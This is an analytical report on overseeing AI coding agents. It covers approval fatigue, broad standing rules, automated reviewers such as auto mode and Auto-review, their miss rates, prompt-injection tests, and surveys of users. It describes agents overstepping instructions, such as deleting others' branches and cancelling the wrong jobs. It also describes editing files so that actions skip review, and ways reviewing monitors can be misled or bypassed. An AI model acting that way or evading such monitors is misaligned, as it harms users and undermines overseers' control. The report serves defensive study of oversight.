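In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,212 code changes made by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-authored.

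| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Changes with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages overstate the decline in careful review, because the company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes as before. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number that got a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65. Silent approvals grew from about 50 to 155, and changes that no person reviewed grew from about 11 to 99.

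The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and to have let the extra work through with less attention. A reviewer in Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model would behave similarly.

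Reviewers seemed at least as careful with AI-authored changes as with others. After the target was in place, and adjusting for size, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. But by the end there were few other changes left for comparison, and the label may have covered some kinds of work more than others.

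### What the revert rate can miss

The company stopped having a person review roughly a third of its changes, and the share of changes that were reverts, which undo work already merged into the project, fell slightly. If the missing human reviews had been catching many serious faults, reverts should have become more common. The lack of visible sudden damage supports people who want fewer approvals, but it doesn't show what would happen with no review, because automated review had taken over much of the work.

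Reverts are also a coarse measure, because developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but they couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Reassuringly, they found that within two weeks of an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same project.

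Someone also has to notice a fault before anyone can revert the code. A security hole may stay hidden for months, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reverted. When fewer people read the code, such problems may take longer to find. A revert rate used to judge the effect of less review could then stay flat partly because fewer people are reading the code.

Growth in output also lowers the revert rate, because a revert comes later than the change it undoes. If developers revert 2% of changes a month after making them, and output grows by 10% a month, reverts make up only 1.8% of each month's changes. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold even as their share of all changes fell. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not suddenly drop, and say they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

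### From approving to monitoring

People can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, when manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%.

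Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to monitoring the work as a whole, and aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

This is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Users on automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while those who see every request can refuse one, so part of the increase in interruptions may be replacing refusals. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The default settings also pushed new users towards approving each action.

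The reasons for interrupting also vary, so an interruption shows that someone was present but not always that they had caught a mistake. In a sample that a model sorted, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The people with 750 sessions were also unusual. The comparison covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so people with 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Users who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have switched it off or left before reaching 750 sessions.

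Monitoring, like checking after a run of steps, doesn't suit actions that the agent can't undo. A separate analysis in the study, covering agents that outside developers built on Anthropic's models, classed only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 actions would contain fewer than two on average. Asking a person to approve just those would take little time, if the software could recognize them beforehand.

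### One rule for every Python command

Records of answered requests leave out every action that a standing rule already allowed. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users had a standing rule allowing every command that begins with `python`, even though people at an AI company should know the risks better than most. They don't give an exact number.

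A developer might easily create such a rule after repeatedly approving `python test.py`. The rule lets the agent run any Python program, including one it wrote a minute ago, even though it looks like permission to run tests. For example, `python cleanup.py` could delete a folder or send its contents to a stranger. The agent can also put a short program directly into the command, leaving no file to inspect. In Codex, the rule also lets these commands run outside the sandbox, so a single answer about a test script can remove both of the product's main controls.

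Trębacz and colleagues also found a settings file that always allowed a command for starting another Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox switched off. This is a batched approval that covers far more than it seems to, because the second agent can then act without further approval.

Broad rules are common among Claude Code's users too. As of June 2026, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python or similar tools that were almost as broad. If the last two figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; if they are shares of users with rules, about half did, or about a quarter of all users. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests bypassed.

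Trębacz and colleagues blame blanket rules on the frustration of frequent requests, and Anthropic says that many users set up such rules for convenience. Neither tested whether people who receive more requests write broader rules. If they do, asking too often reduces safety even among people who read every request, because their rules eventually stop important requests from reaching them.

### Drug alerts after a change of software

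Hospitals have dealt with ignored warnings for much longer. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) studied a Boston hospital that replaced its own records system with a commercial one in 2015. Both systems warned clinicians who prescribed two drugs that interact. After the switch, the number of these warnings that interrupted clinicians rose from roughly 2 to 11 per 100 orders. The share of the most severe warnings that led clinicians to cancel one of the drugs fell from 100% to 8.4%.

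The old system did not let clinicians override its most severe warnings. They had to give up one of the drugs to continue, so acceptance was 100% by design. The new system let them dismiss any warning, so the fall to 8.4% can't show how much alert fatigue reduced their attention.

The medium-severity warnings allow a fairer comparison, because clinicians could override them in both systems. Acceptance of these warnings fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The new system warned about many more drug pairs, some of them less important, but that can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell from 29.6% to 8.9% for the same pair, the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach drug omeprazole.

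Several other things had changed at the same time. The old system showed a warning as soon as the clinician chose a drug, and asked for a reason before allowing an override. The new one showed all the warnings together when the clinician signed the orders, and a single click dismissed them all. It also handled severe and minor warnings in much the same way, apart from color, icon and label.

In March 2016, the hospital hid the least severe warnings unless a clinician asked for them, which halved the interruptions from drug-interaction warnings. Acceptance of the most severe warnings rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was real but that other differences mattered more. However, this was a fairly weak test of fatigue because clinicians also received warnings about doses, allergies and other matters, so the total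 fell by only a fifth, from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Clinicians who had already learned to distrust the warnings may also not have noticed the improvement.

The researchers suspect that the loss of clear severity levels was the main reason acceptance fell. When the hospital added such levels to its old system years earlier, acceptance of medium warnings rose from 10% to 29%. For agents, this suggests blocking the few actions that nobody should approve, and making a request to delete a database look very different from a request to run a test. But a low acceptance rate is as ambiguous here as a high one is for Claude Code. A doctor may have good reason to prescribe both drugs and monitor the patient, and the study did not measure whether more patients came to harm.

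## Automated review in place of human approval

If people approve nearly every request they see, a second model might review them better. In Yan's model-filtered group, a model only chose which actions people had to judge. In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, the model also denies actions, and a person gets involved only in exceptional cases.

### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose Claude Code is in auto mode, fixing the JavaScript bug from the earlier example. It reads the code and edits two files in the project folder without review, because reading changes nothing and the developer can inspect and undo the edits with version control. It then proposes `npm test`, which goes to the reviewing model because it is a shell command. Web requests, calls to outside services and edits outside the project folder also go to the reviewing model.

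Claude Code still applies standing rules before the automated review, except for allow rules that would let the agent run almost any code, such as a rule allowing every Python command. It sets those rules aside when a user enters auto mode because, as Anthropic points out, the commands that can do the most damage would otherwise skip the review.

The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is told to block when in doubt. Most commands, probably including `npm test`, pass this fast filter and run. If the filter flags a command, the model gets the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. It compares the command with more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion or switching off security logs, then considers the exceptions and what the user has authorized.

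If the second stage also blocks the command, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, approvals go back to the person. If the agent is running unattended, the program stops instead. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry and doesn't make the user wait.

Anthropic has since added a set of actions that auto mode should never allow, even at the user's request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. Its published test results come from Claude Code.

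### Why the reviewing model does not read the agent's explanations

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's own messages because they could mislead the reviewing model. For example, an agent proposing to delete a branch might assert that the branch is its own, and the reviewing model might accept this as true. Claude Code also removes the output of the agent's tools, because a web page or file can contain instructions that an attacker has planted to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection.

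Anthropic also tried giving the reviewing model different information. The model did worse on real cases of overreach when it received the agent's messages and the tool output as well. It missed the fewest cases when it received only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The first result fits Kodathala and colleagues' finding that models refused more harmful requests when they read text built from the action itself.

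The disadvantage is that the reviewing model lacks some facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewing model can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since used ordinary software to supply a few of these facts. For example, before the agent uploads code, the software checks whether the destination is public, because a command that is routine for a private destination could leak the code if the destination is public.

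When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything in it looks authorized even if it isn't. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction at the handover, and reviews the second agent's actions again before the results come back.

### False alarms and misses

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions in spring 2026:

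| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch harmful actions the filter missed. If one in 1,000 actions is harmful, then over 10,000 actions the second stage removes about 810 false alarms but also lets through one harmful action that the filter had flagged. That seems a reasonable trade-off unless that action is disastrous.

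Most of the remaining blocks would still be mistakes. Under the same assumption, auto mode would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones. Users who notice this may start to dismiss blocks as readily as they used to approve requests.

The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, since it represents about nine misses in 52 cases and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, and the miss rate for those cases could be quite different.

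### Auto mode compared with people

Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands in the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of them. The testers' performance declined over a session, but auto mode's did not. Auto mode blocked 800 of these commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. Having these testers check everything that auto mode let through would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

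This is strong evidence that auto mode is better than inattentive approval. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with the testers' tasks. The experiment hardly tested auto mode's harder task, which is determining whether a user has consented to a dangerous action.

Records of real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also doesn't account for how often the safety systems flag sessions in each mode.

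Auto mode has improved since the spring. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to strengthen the reviewing model. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Auto mode also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo shared. Anthropic has not published a new figure for the 52 real cases.

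### Loose instructions taken as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. The model identifies the force-push but treats the instruction as consent to it. It can make the same mistake after an earlier approval of a similar action.

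Auto mode is supposed to block two similar actions from Anthropic's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In the other, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job on a computing cluster with the most similar name, even though that job could have been someone else's.

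Both instructions leave out the detail that matters (which branches, or whose job). The person who gave the instruction knows what they meant, but the reviewing model has to guess, however well it reasons. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewing model's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Asking the user would often settle the matter. "Did you mean the branches on the server too?" is probably also easier to answer attentively than "Allow this command?", because users can't give it the same reflexive yes every time. None of the studies of auto mode compared the two kinds of question.

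### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on AmPermBench, a set of 128 tasks with ambiguous instructions. An agent had to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files in a simulated environment. The instructions ranged from naming one exact job to remarking that some old jobs "could use attention". Fixed rules determined which items the agent was allowed to touch, and the environment always included similar items belonging to other people or projects.

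| Task | Unsafe actions that auto mode allowed | Safe actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Delete stored files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |

The first two rows closely resemble Anthropic's examples. Auto mode is supposed to block such actions, but in this test it missed about half of the unsafe job cancellations and three-quarters of the unsafe branch deletions.

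In 51 of the 115 misses, the reviewing model never received the action because it was an edit to a file in the project folder, which went through unreviewed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it often edited the file that listed those items instead. In many real projects, editing such a list would not delete anything, but it could where software builds servers or runs jobs from files in the project, which is common in operations work.

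Even among the actions it reviewed, the model allowed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). It caught broad commands somewhat more often than precise commands aimed at the wrong item, perhaps because a long list of deletions looks more suspicious than a single one. On systems labeled as high-risk, it blocked a larger share of both unsafe and safe actions, so misses fell from 88% to 75% but false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

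The 81% is compatible with Anthropic's 17% because the cases differed. Anthropic's came from ordinary work, whereas Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They also used a single agent model and simulated tools, and Anthropic has since changed auto mode. The benchmark shows where the review is weak, but a team whose agents mostly edit code in a private project would rarely encounter the conditions it tests.

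A reviewer can't count on the agent to be careful when a request is vague. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model in a follow-up with approvals switched off. When agents acted, they touched something they shouldn't have in 9.6% of runs if the instruction named its target, and in 75.1% if it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one". Wording that placed the task on a shared or production system barely changed how often they acted. The researchers recommend naming the exact target and keeping a person involved for shared systems such as deployments and network traffic.

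### Reviewing what a command does

A clearer instruction doesn't help when the danger is in the code that a command runs, because the reviewing model may see only a harmless-looking name, such as `npm test`. *Shall We Approve?*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), presents a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, without network access. Caper then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. It keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state.

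Wu and colleagues compared this with auto mode on two sets of tasks. In the first, ordinary development requests could lead to a specific harm, and with auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code reduced this to 10.0%. In the second set, the user asked the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and the share of tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

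The report of effects also reduced false alarms. Wu and colleagues paired each tool in the second set with a harmless twin that had the same name and command. With only the conversation, Caper's reviewing model could be cautious but couldn't tell the tools from their twins, and it blocked 62% of the twins. When it also had the report, it blocked 1%.

The researchers used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both systems, so the figures reflect auto mode's design but not exactly the product Anthropic sells. Running a command first works only if the trial can do no damage. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent email. A program could also run harmlessly during the trial and cause damage later.

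### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

Codex relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's guide *Auto-review*, the reviewing model checks only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox or contacting an unfamiliar website. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests it received and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, a reduction that Trębacz and colleagues put at roughly 200-fold. In their tests on synthetic cases of overreach, Auto-review caught 90.3%.

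| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that reach the reviewing model | Most shell commands, web requests, outside services, edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or the usual policy |
| What the model reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and tool output |
| Denials that halt the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
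| Published miss rate for overreach | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates in the last row aren't directly comparable, although Auto-review's is about half of Anthropic's. Anthropic's cases were real mistakes by agents, while OpenAI's were synthetic, which could make them easier or harder. The two systems also review different actions. If an agent deletes the wrong file inside its sandbox, Auto-review never receives the action, so the 9.7% doesn't count it as a miss. The 9.7% is *m* in the formula for the overall miss rate, and OpenAI has not published *q*, the share of harmful actions that reach the reviewer.

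The false-alarm figures aren't comparable either. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocks. Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. The remaining 0.9% are false alarms only if the staff were right to approve them, and the researchers argue that people often approve requests without understanding what they allow.

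Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against the same 720 prompt injection attempts. According to Anthropic, none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against Codex with Auto-review. But without any review, the attacks succeeded less than 0.1% of the time against the Claude models and 19% of the time against Codex. Because the Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode works. Auto-review seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and OpenAI released a new version soon afterwards.

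### Low-risk code changes at Meta

Meta uses automated review at a later point, when a finished code change is about to enter the company's shared code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), describes a system called RADAR that approves some changes without a human reviewer. The company built it because the number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year, and reviewers were falling behind.

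A change has to pass several checks. RADAR first excludes sensitive code, such as code that falls under financial reporting rules. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident. By default, a change qualifies only if it falls in the safest 5% when a person wrote it, or the safest 20% when an AI tool did. For AI tasks with a good record, the cutoff is the safest 50%. A language model then reviews the code and must rate the change as safe with high confidence. Automated tests also have to pass.

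To qualify, one of Meta's recurring AI tasks must go 60 days without causing a production incident, and must have few reverted changes and few rejections by people. A task that causes trouble can lose its permission. The European payment exemption that depends on a bank's fraud rate is similar. A task's record is a better basis for a standing rule than a developer's wish to stop seeing requests.

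By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes. Review time was 35% shorter. They also report that the time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", which can't be literally correct because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

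The low incident rate partly reflects which changes RADAR handles. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have less than a thirteenth of the flagged changes' incident rate before any review, and RADAR handles an even safer group. The incident figure also includes changes that RADAR reviewed but passed on to people, so human reviewers may be partly responsible for the low rate.

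The researchers acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that their comparison is not a causal estimate. Meta could learn more by also sending human reviewers a random sample of the changes that RADAR would approve. The sample would have to be large because incidents are rare in this group. Still, the record shows that a company can identify hundreds of thousands of changes that rarely cause trouble when they skip human review, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

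### The case that friction makes people less safe

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests are themselves a security problem. Frustrated users remove the sandbox by switching to full access, write rules that are far too broad, or approve commands they don't understand. If this is right, automated review should be compared with what people do when they are tired of being asked, rather than with an ideal reviewer.

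Suppose people who carefully read every request miss 5% of harmful actions, and an automated reviewer misses 17%. Suppose also that some users find the requests so annoying that they turn off all protection, which lets every harmful action through. If more than about one user in eight does this, manual approval is less safe for the group as a whole than automated review, even if everyone else reviews carefully.

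Such behavior seems to be common. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permissions at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. However, "don't ask again" can be a sensible answer for a test command, and some people who bypass permissions work in containers where little can go wrong. Nobody has yet randomly varied the number of approval requests to measure how many people switch protection off as a result.

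Employers can also prevent staff from giving an agent full access. In an account of its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) describes settings that require the agent to stay in a sandbox and that staff can't override. Under such a policy, people annoyed by approval requests can't switch to full access, although they can still approve requests without reading them. The friction argument is therefore strongest for individuals and small teams, who have no administrator to stop them from switching.

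Eric Brandwine, of Amazon's security team, made a related argument in a June 2026 interview with The Register, headlined *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. He objected to having a person approve every step because, he said, people who approve at high speed stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes Amazon's alternative, "accountability end to end", in which each agent has its own identity, logs record which person it acted for, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for what it does.

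This gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, and it makes mistakes easier to trace. But a log can't restore a deleted database, so accountability works best for actions that someone can reverse. After a series of incidents, Amazon also introduced extra reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This is compatible with Brandwine's view if the engineers review a limited number of important changes rather than approve every step.

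### What the companies warn about

The makers of both reviewing systems say their systems offer no guarantees. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands the user had not authorized. They also warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. More capable reviewing models did better in OpenAI's tests, but they still can't block actions that are never sent to them for review.

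Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched approvals off, even with a 17% miss rate, but arguably a step backwards for those who actually examine every request. The company advises against substituting it for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and repeated this advice in the August 2026 announcement that made auto mode the default.

Auto mode lets an action run if the reviewing model judges that the user authorized it. When a dangerous action gets through, the most common reason is a misjgudment about the user's consent. Before the work begins, a developer who wants to approve production changes personally therefore has to either write a rule that always requires approval for those commands or leave auto mode.

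## Surveys of users and of approval interfaces

To write such a rule, developers have to know which actions they want to judge personally. Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about this in 18 interviews between June and August 2026, and then in a survey of 115 people. Eight of the 115 had not noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about requests.

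### What practitioners say they do with requests

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These groups overlap slightly because respondents could give more than one answer. Many look for one particular detail, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title. Someone who reads only the title may be reading the agent's own description of the proposed action.

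A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected ones. If people really do this, skimming the rest may add little risk. This works only when people can tell from the request that it is risky, which they can't with `npm test`.

The answers depend on how the question is worded. Elsewhere in the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so at least 24 people said this without also saying they read requests carefully. Observed behavior looks less careful than either figure suggests, since only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The testers were different people, so subtracting one percentage from the other would not measure the gap between what people say and what they do. Salerno and colleagues also cite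 an eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, in which developers reviewed AI-labeled code differently from how they said they would.

Surveys are a good way to learn why people approve actions and what they would like to change. They can't measure the miss rate, because someone who has approved a harmful action often doesn't know it. This survey also recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

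### What makes a request acceptable

| Request | Response | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to approve | 98.1% |
| Action in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to approve | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to approve | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to approve | 69.2% |
| Action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to approve | 67.3% |
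| Access to sensitive data | Would never approve | 61.7% |
| Administrator (root) access | Would never approve | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never approve | 23.4% |

People are more comfortable when an agent stays within one file or folder. But an agent can stay within its permissions and still make edits that aren't part of the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. A sandbox can keep an agent inside a folder, but a person or a reviewing model has to judge whether an edit fits the task.

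Interviewees slowed down for unfamiliar commands, but several relaxed once an agent had worked well for a while. In the survey, 57.0% of respondents were more likely to approve an action when they trusted the tool or its maker. Relying on that trust is reasonable for routine work, but a record of running tests correctly does not show that an agent can choose the right database to delete.

Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. One, who had seen an agent ask to delete the computer's C drive, questions deletion requests, prefers to make justified deletions personally, and relies on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that each request state whether and how the user can reverse the action, with a stronger warning if it is irreversible. The software would have to check that the backup exists, because falsely promising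 recovery could be worse than not promising it.

### What a yes or a no means

Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval should not by itself count as a preference, because interviewees described clicking through familiar requests when they were tired or had a deadline. If a program began running a kind of command automatically after a developer had approved it ten times, it might be doing something the developer didn't want.

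The scope of a refusal can also be unclear. A user who refuses to let an agent open a password file might mean only that file, or might want the agent to drop any approach that needs the password. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new method respected the earlier refusals.

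When a user refuses an action, the agent should often look for another way to do the task. For example, a user who refuses a download may want the agent to use a copy already on the computer. Separate buttons for "find another way" and "drop this approach" would make the user's answer clearer, but the second is harder to enforce. An ordinary program can block a particular command, but a model would probably have to judge whether a new command belongs to the rejected approach.

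### Predicting what a person would allow

If software could predict people's careful decisions, it could ask them less often. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether people would let an assistant share a piece of personal data with a tool. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by answering 20 questions about sharing data. Participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

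Participants chose "always share" for 56% of the data needed for entertainment but only 22% of the data needed for finance. They withheld their Social Security number in 46% of cases, even though such details are often essential to the task. They were much freer with data that seemed harmless, sharing the name of an online workspace in 89% of cases where the tool had no use for it.

Almost all participants (97%) shared at least one unnecessary item. Much of this oversharing came from misjudging what the task required. Participants shared an unnecessary item 78% of the time when they believed it was needed, and 38% of the time when they recognized it as unnecessary. A truthful explanation of why a tool requests the data could therefore reduce oversharing. People might overshare more in ordinary use, because the participants had answered questions about privacy beforehand and each request included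 a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

The researchers then used a language model to predict each person's decisions from their earlier decisions, background and attitudes to privacy, along with suggestions drawn from people who had made similar choices. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 94.4% on the quarter of decisions where the model was most confident, but a user who relied on it only for those would still have to make the other three-quarters themselves.

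About 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals, so a program that always shared would have scored only about 16 points below the predictor's 85.1%. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%, slightly worse than always sharing. With answers from one to four earlier tasks, it scored 77.7%.

The test also covered only "always" and "never" answers. For data that the task needed, participants gave a one-time answer in more than half of cases. The predictor's accuracy on those answers is unknown, and they may be the decisions that people least want software to make for them. When participants answered "never share", the predictor would still have shared the data about 15% of the time.

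### Learning from careless answers

Wu and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it matches the person's own answer. If someone mistakenly chooses "always share" for data the tool doesn't need, a prediction that repeats the mistake counts as correct. The accuracy figure therefore doesn't measure how well the software protects people.

This would matter more for a predictor that learned from everyday approvals. Suppose an agent asks 40 times to read a user's contacts. The user reads ten of the requests, approving six and refusing four, and approves the other 30 without reading them. The recorded approval rate is 90%, but the user approved only 60% of the requests they read. If the user had read fewer, the record would probably look more consistent, and the predictor might become more confident. Wu and colleagues found that people whose choices varied little from one subject to another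 were easier to predict, and a person who approves everything is the easiest to predict.

Such mistakes can also last, because once the software starts approving on the user's behalf, the requests stop and the user has fewer chances to correct it. Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, two update their rules from users' choices without giving users a way to prevent or undo the updates.

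Learning from past decisions may still be useful when users are only occasionally careless. If a user has refused to share their location nine times and then approves once, the software could ask whether they meant it. It could also give more weight to refusals, and to approvals made after the user opened the details. But it can't learn a preference that the user never expressed, so someone who has always approved without reading needs to be asked again under better conditions.

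### What requests show the reviewer

How well people can answer approval requests depends partly on what products display. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 academic papers and the public documentation of 21 production systems as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems stop and ask for approval while the agent is working.

Some of these requests give the user no context. By default, the general-purpose agent Manus asks only whether to allow an action, and so does ChatGPT when it connects to outside services through Actions. Claude Code shows the command. Google's Gemini CLI explains the risk when an agent requests wider permissions, and the coding agent Devin presents a plan at the start and the proposed code changes at the end.

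Wang and colleagues point out that the most informative displays are for plans and file edits, while the most common request is a single command on one line. Reviewers therefore get the most help with edits, which version control can usually undo, and the least with commands that may do permanent damage.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports about agents and users' files to approval requests that showed a command but not its effect. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports, and some users had switched it on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything. This is plausible, but a collection of reports can't show how many people faced the same requests and kept reviewing them.

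### What "always allow" covers

An answer that prevents future approval requests can cover one command or a whole tool, and can last for one session or permanently. The table is based on documentation from Anthropic and GitHub and on tests that Michael and Roesner ran in May and June 2026.

| Product | Answer or setting | What it allows | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell commands | "Yes, and don't ask again" | Commands that match the pattern shown | Permanently, throughout the repository |
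| Claude Code, file edits | The equivalent answer | Further file edits | Until the session ends |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Approve a tool for the session | Any use of that tool | Until the session ends |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow" | One kind of action in a connected app | Until the user changes the setting |
| Claude Cowork | Permission to delete files in a folder | Further deletions there | As long as the task exists, even if the user reopens it later |
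| ChatGPT, chat mode | None | Nothing in advance | Not applicable |

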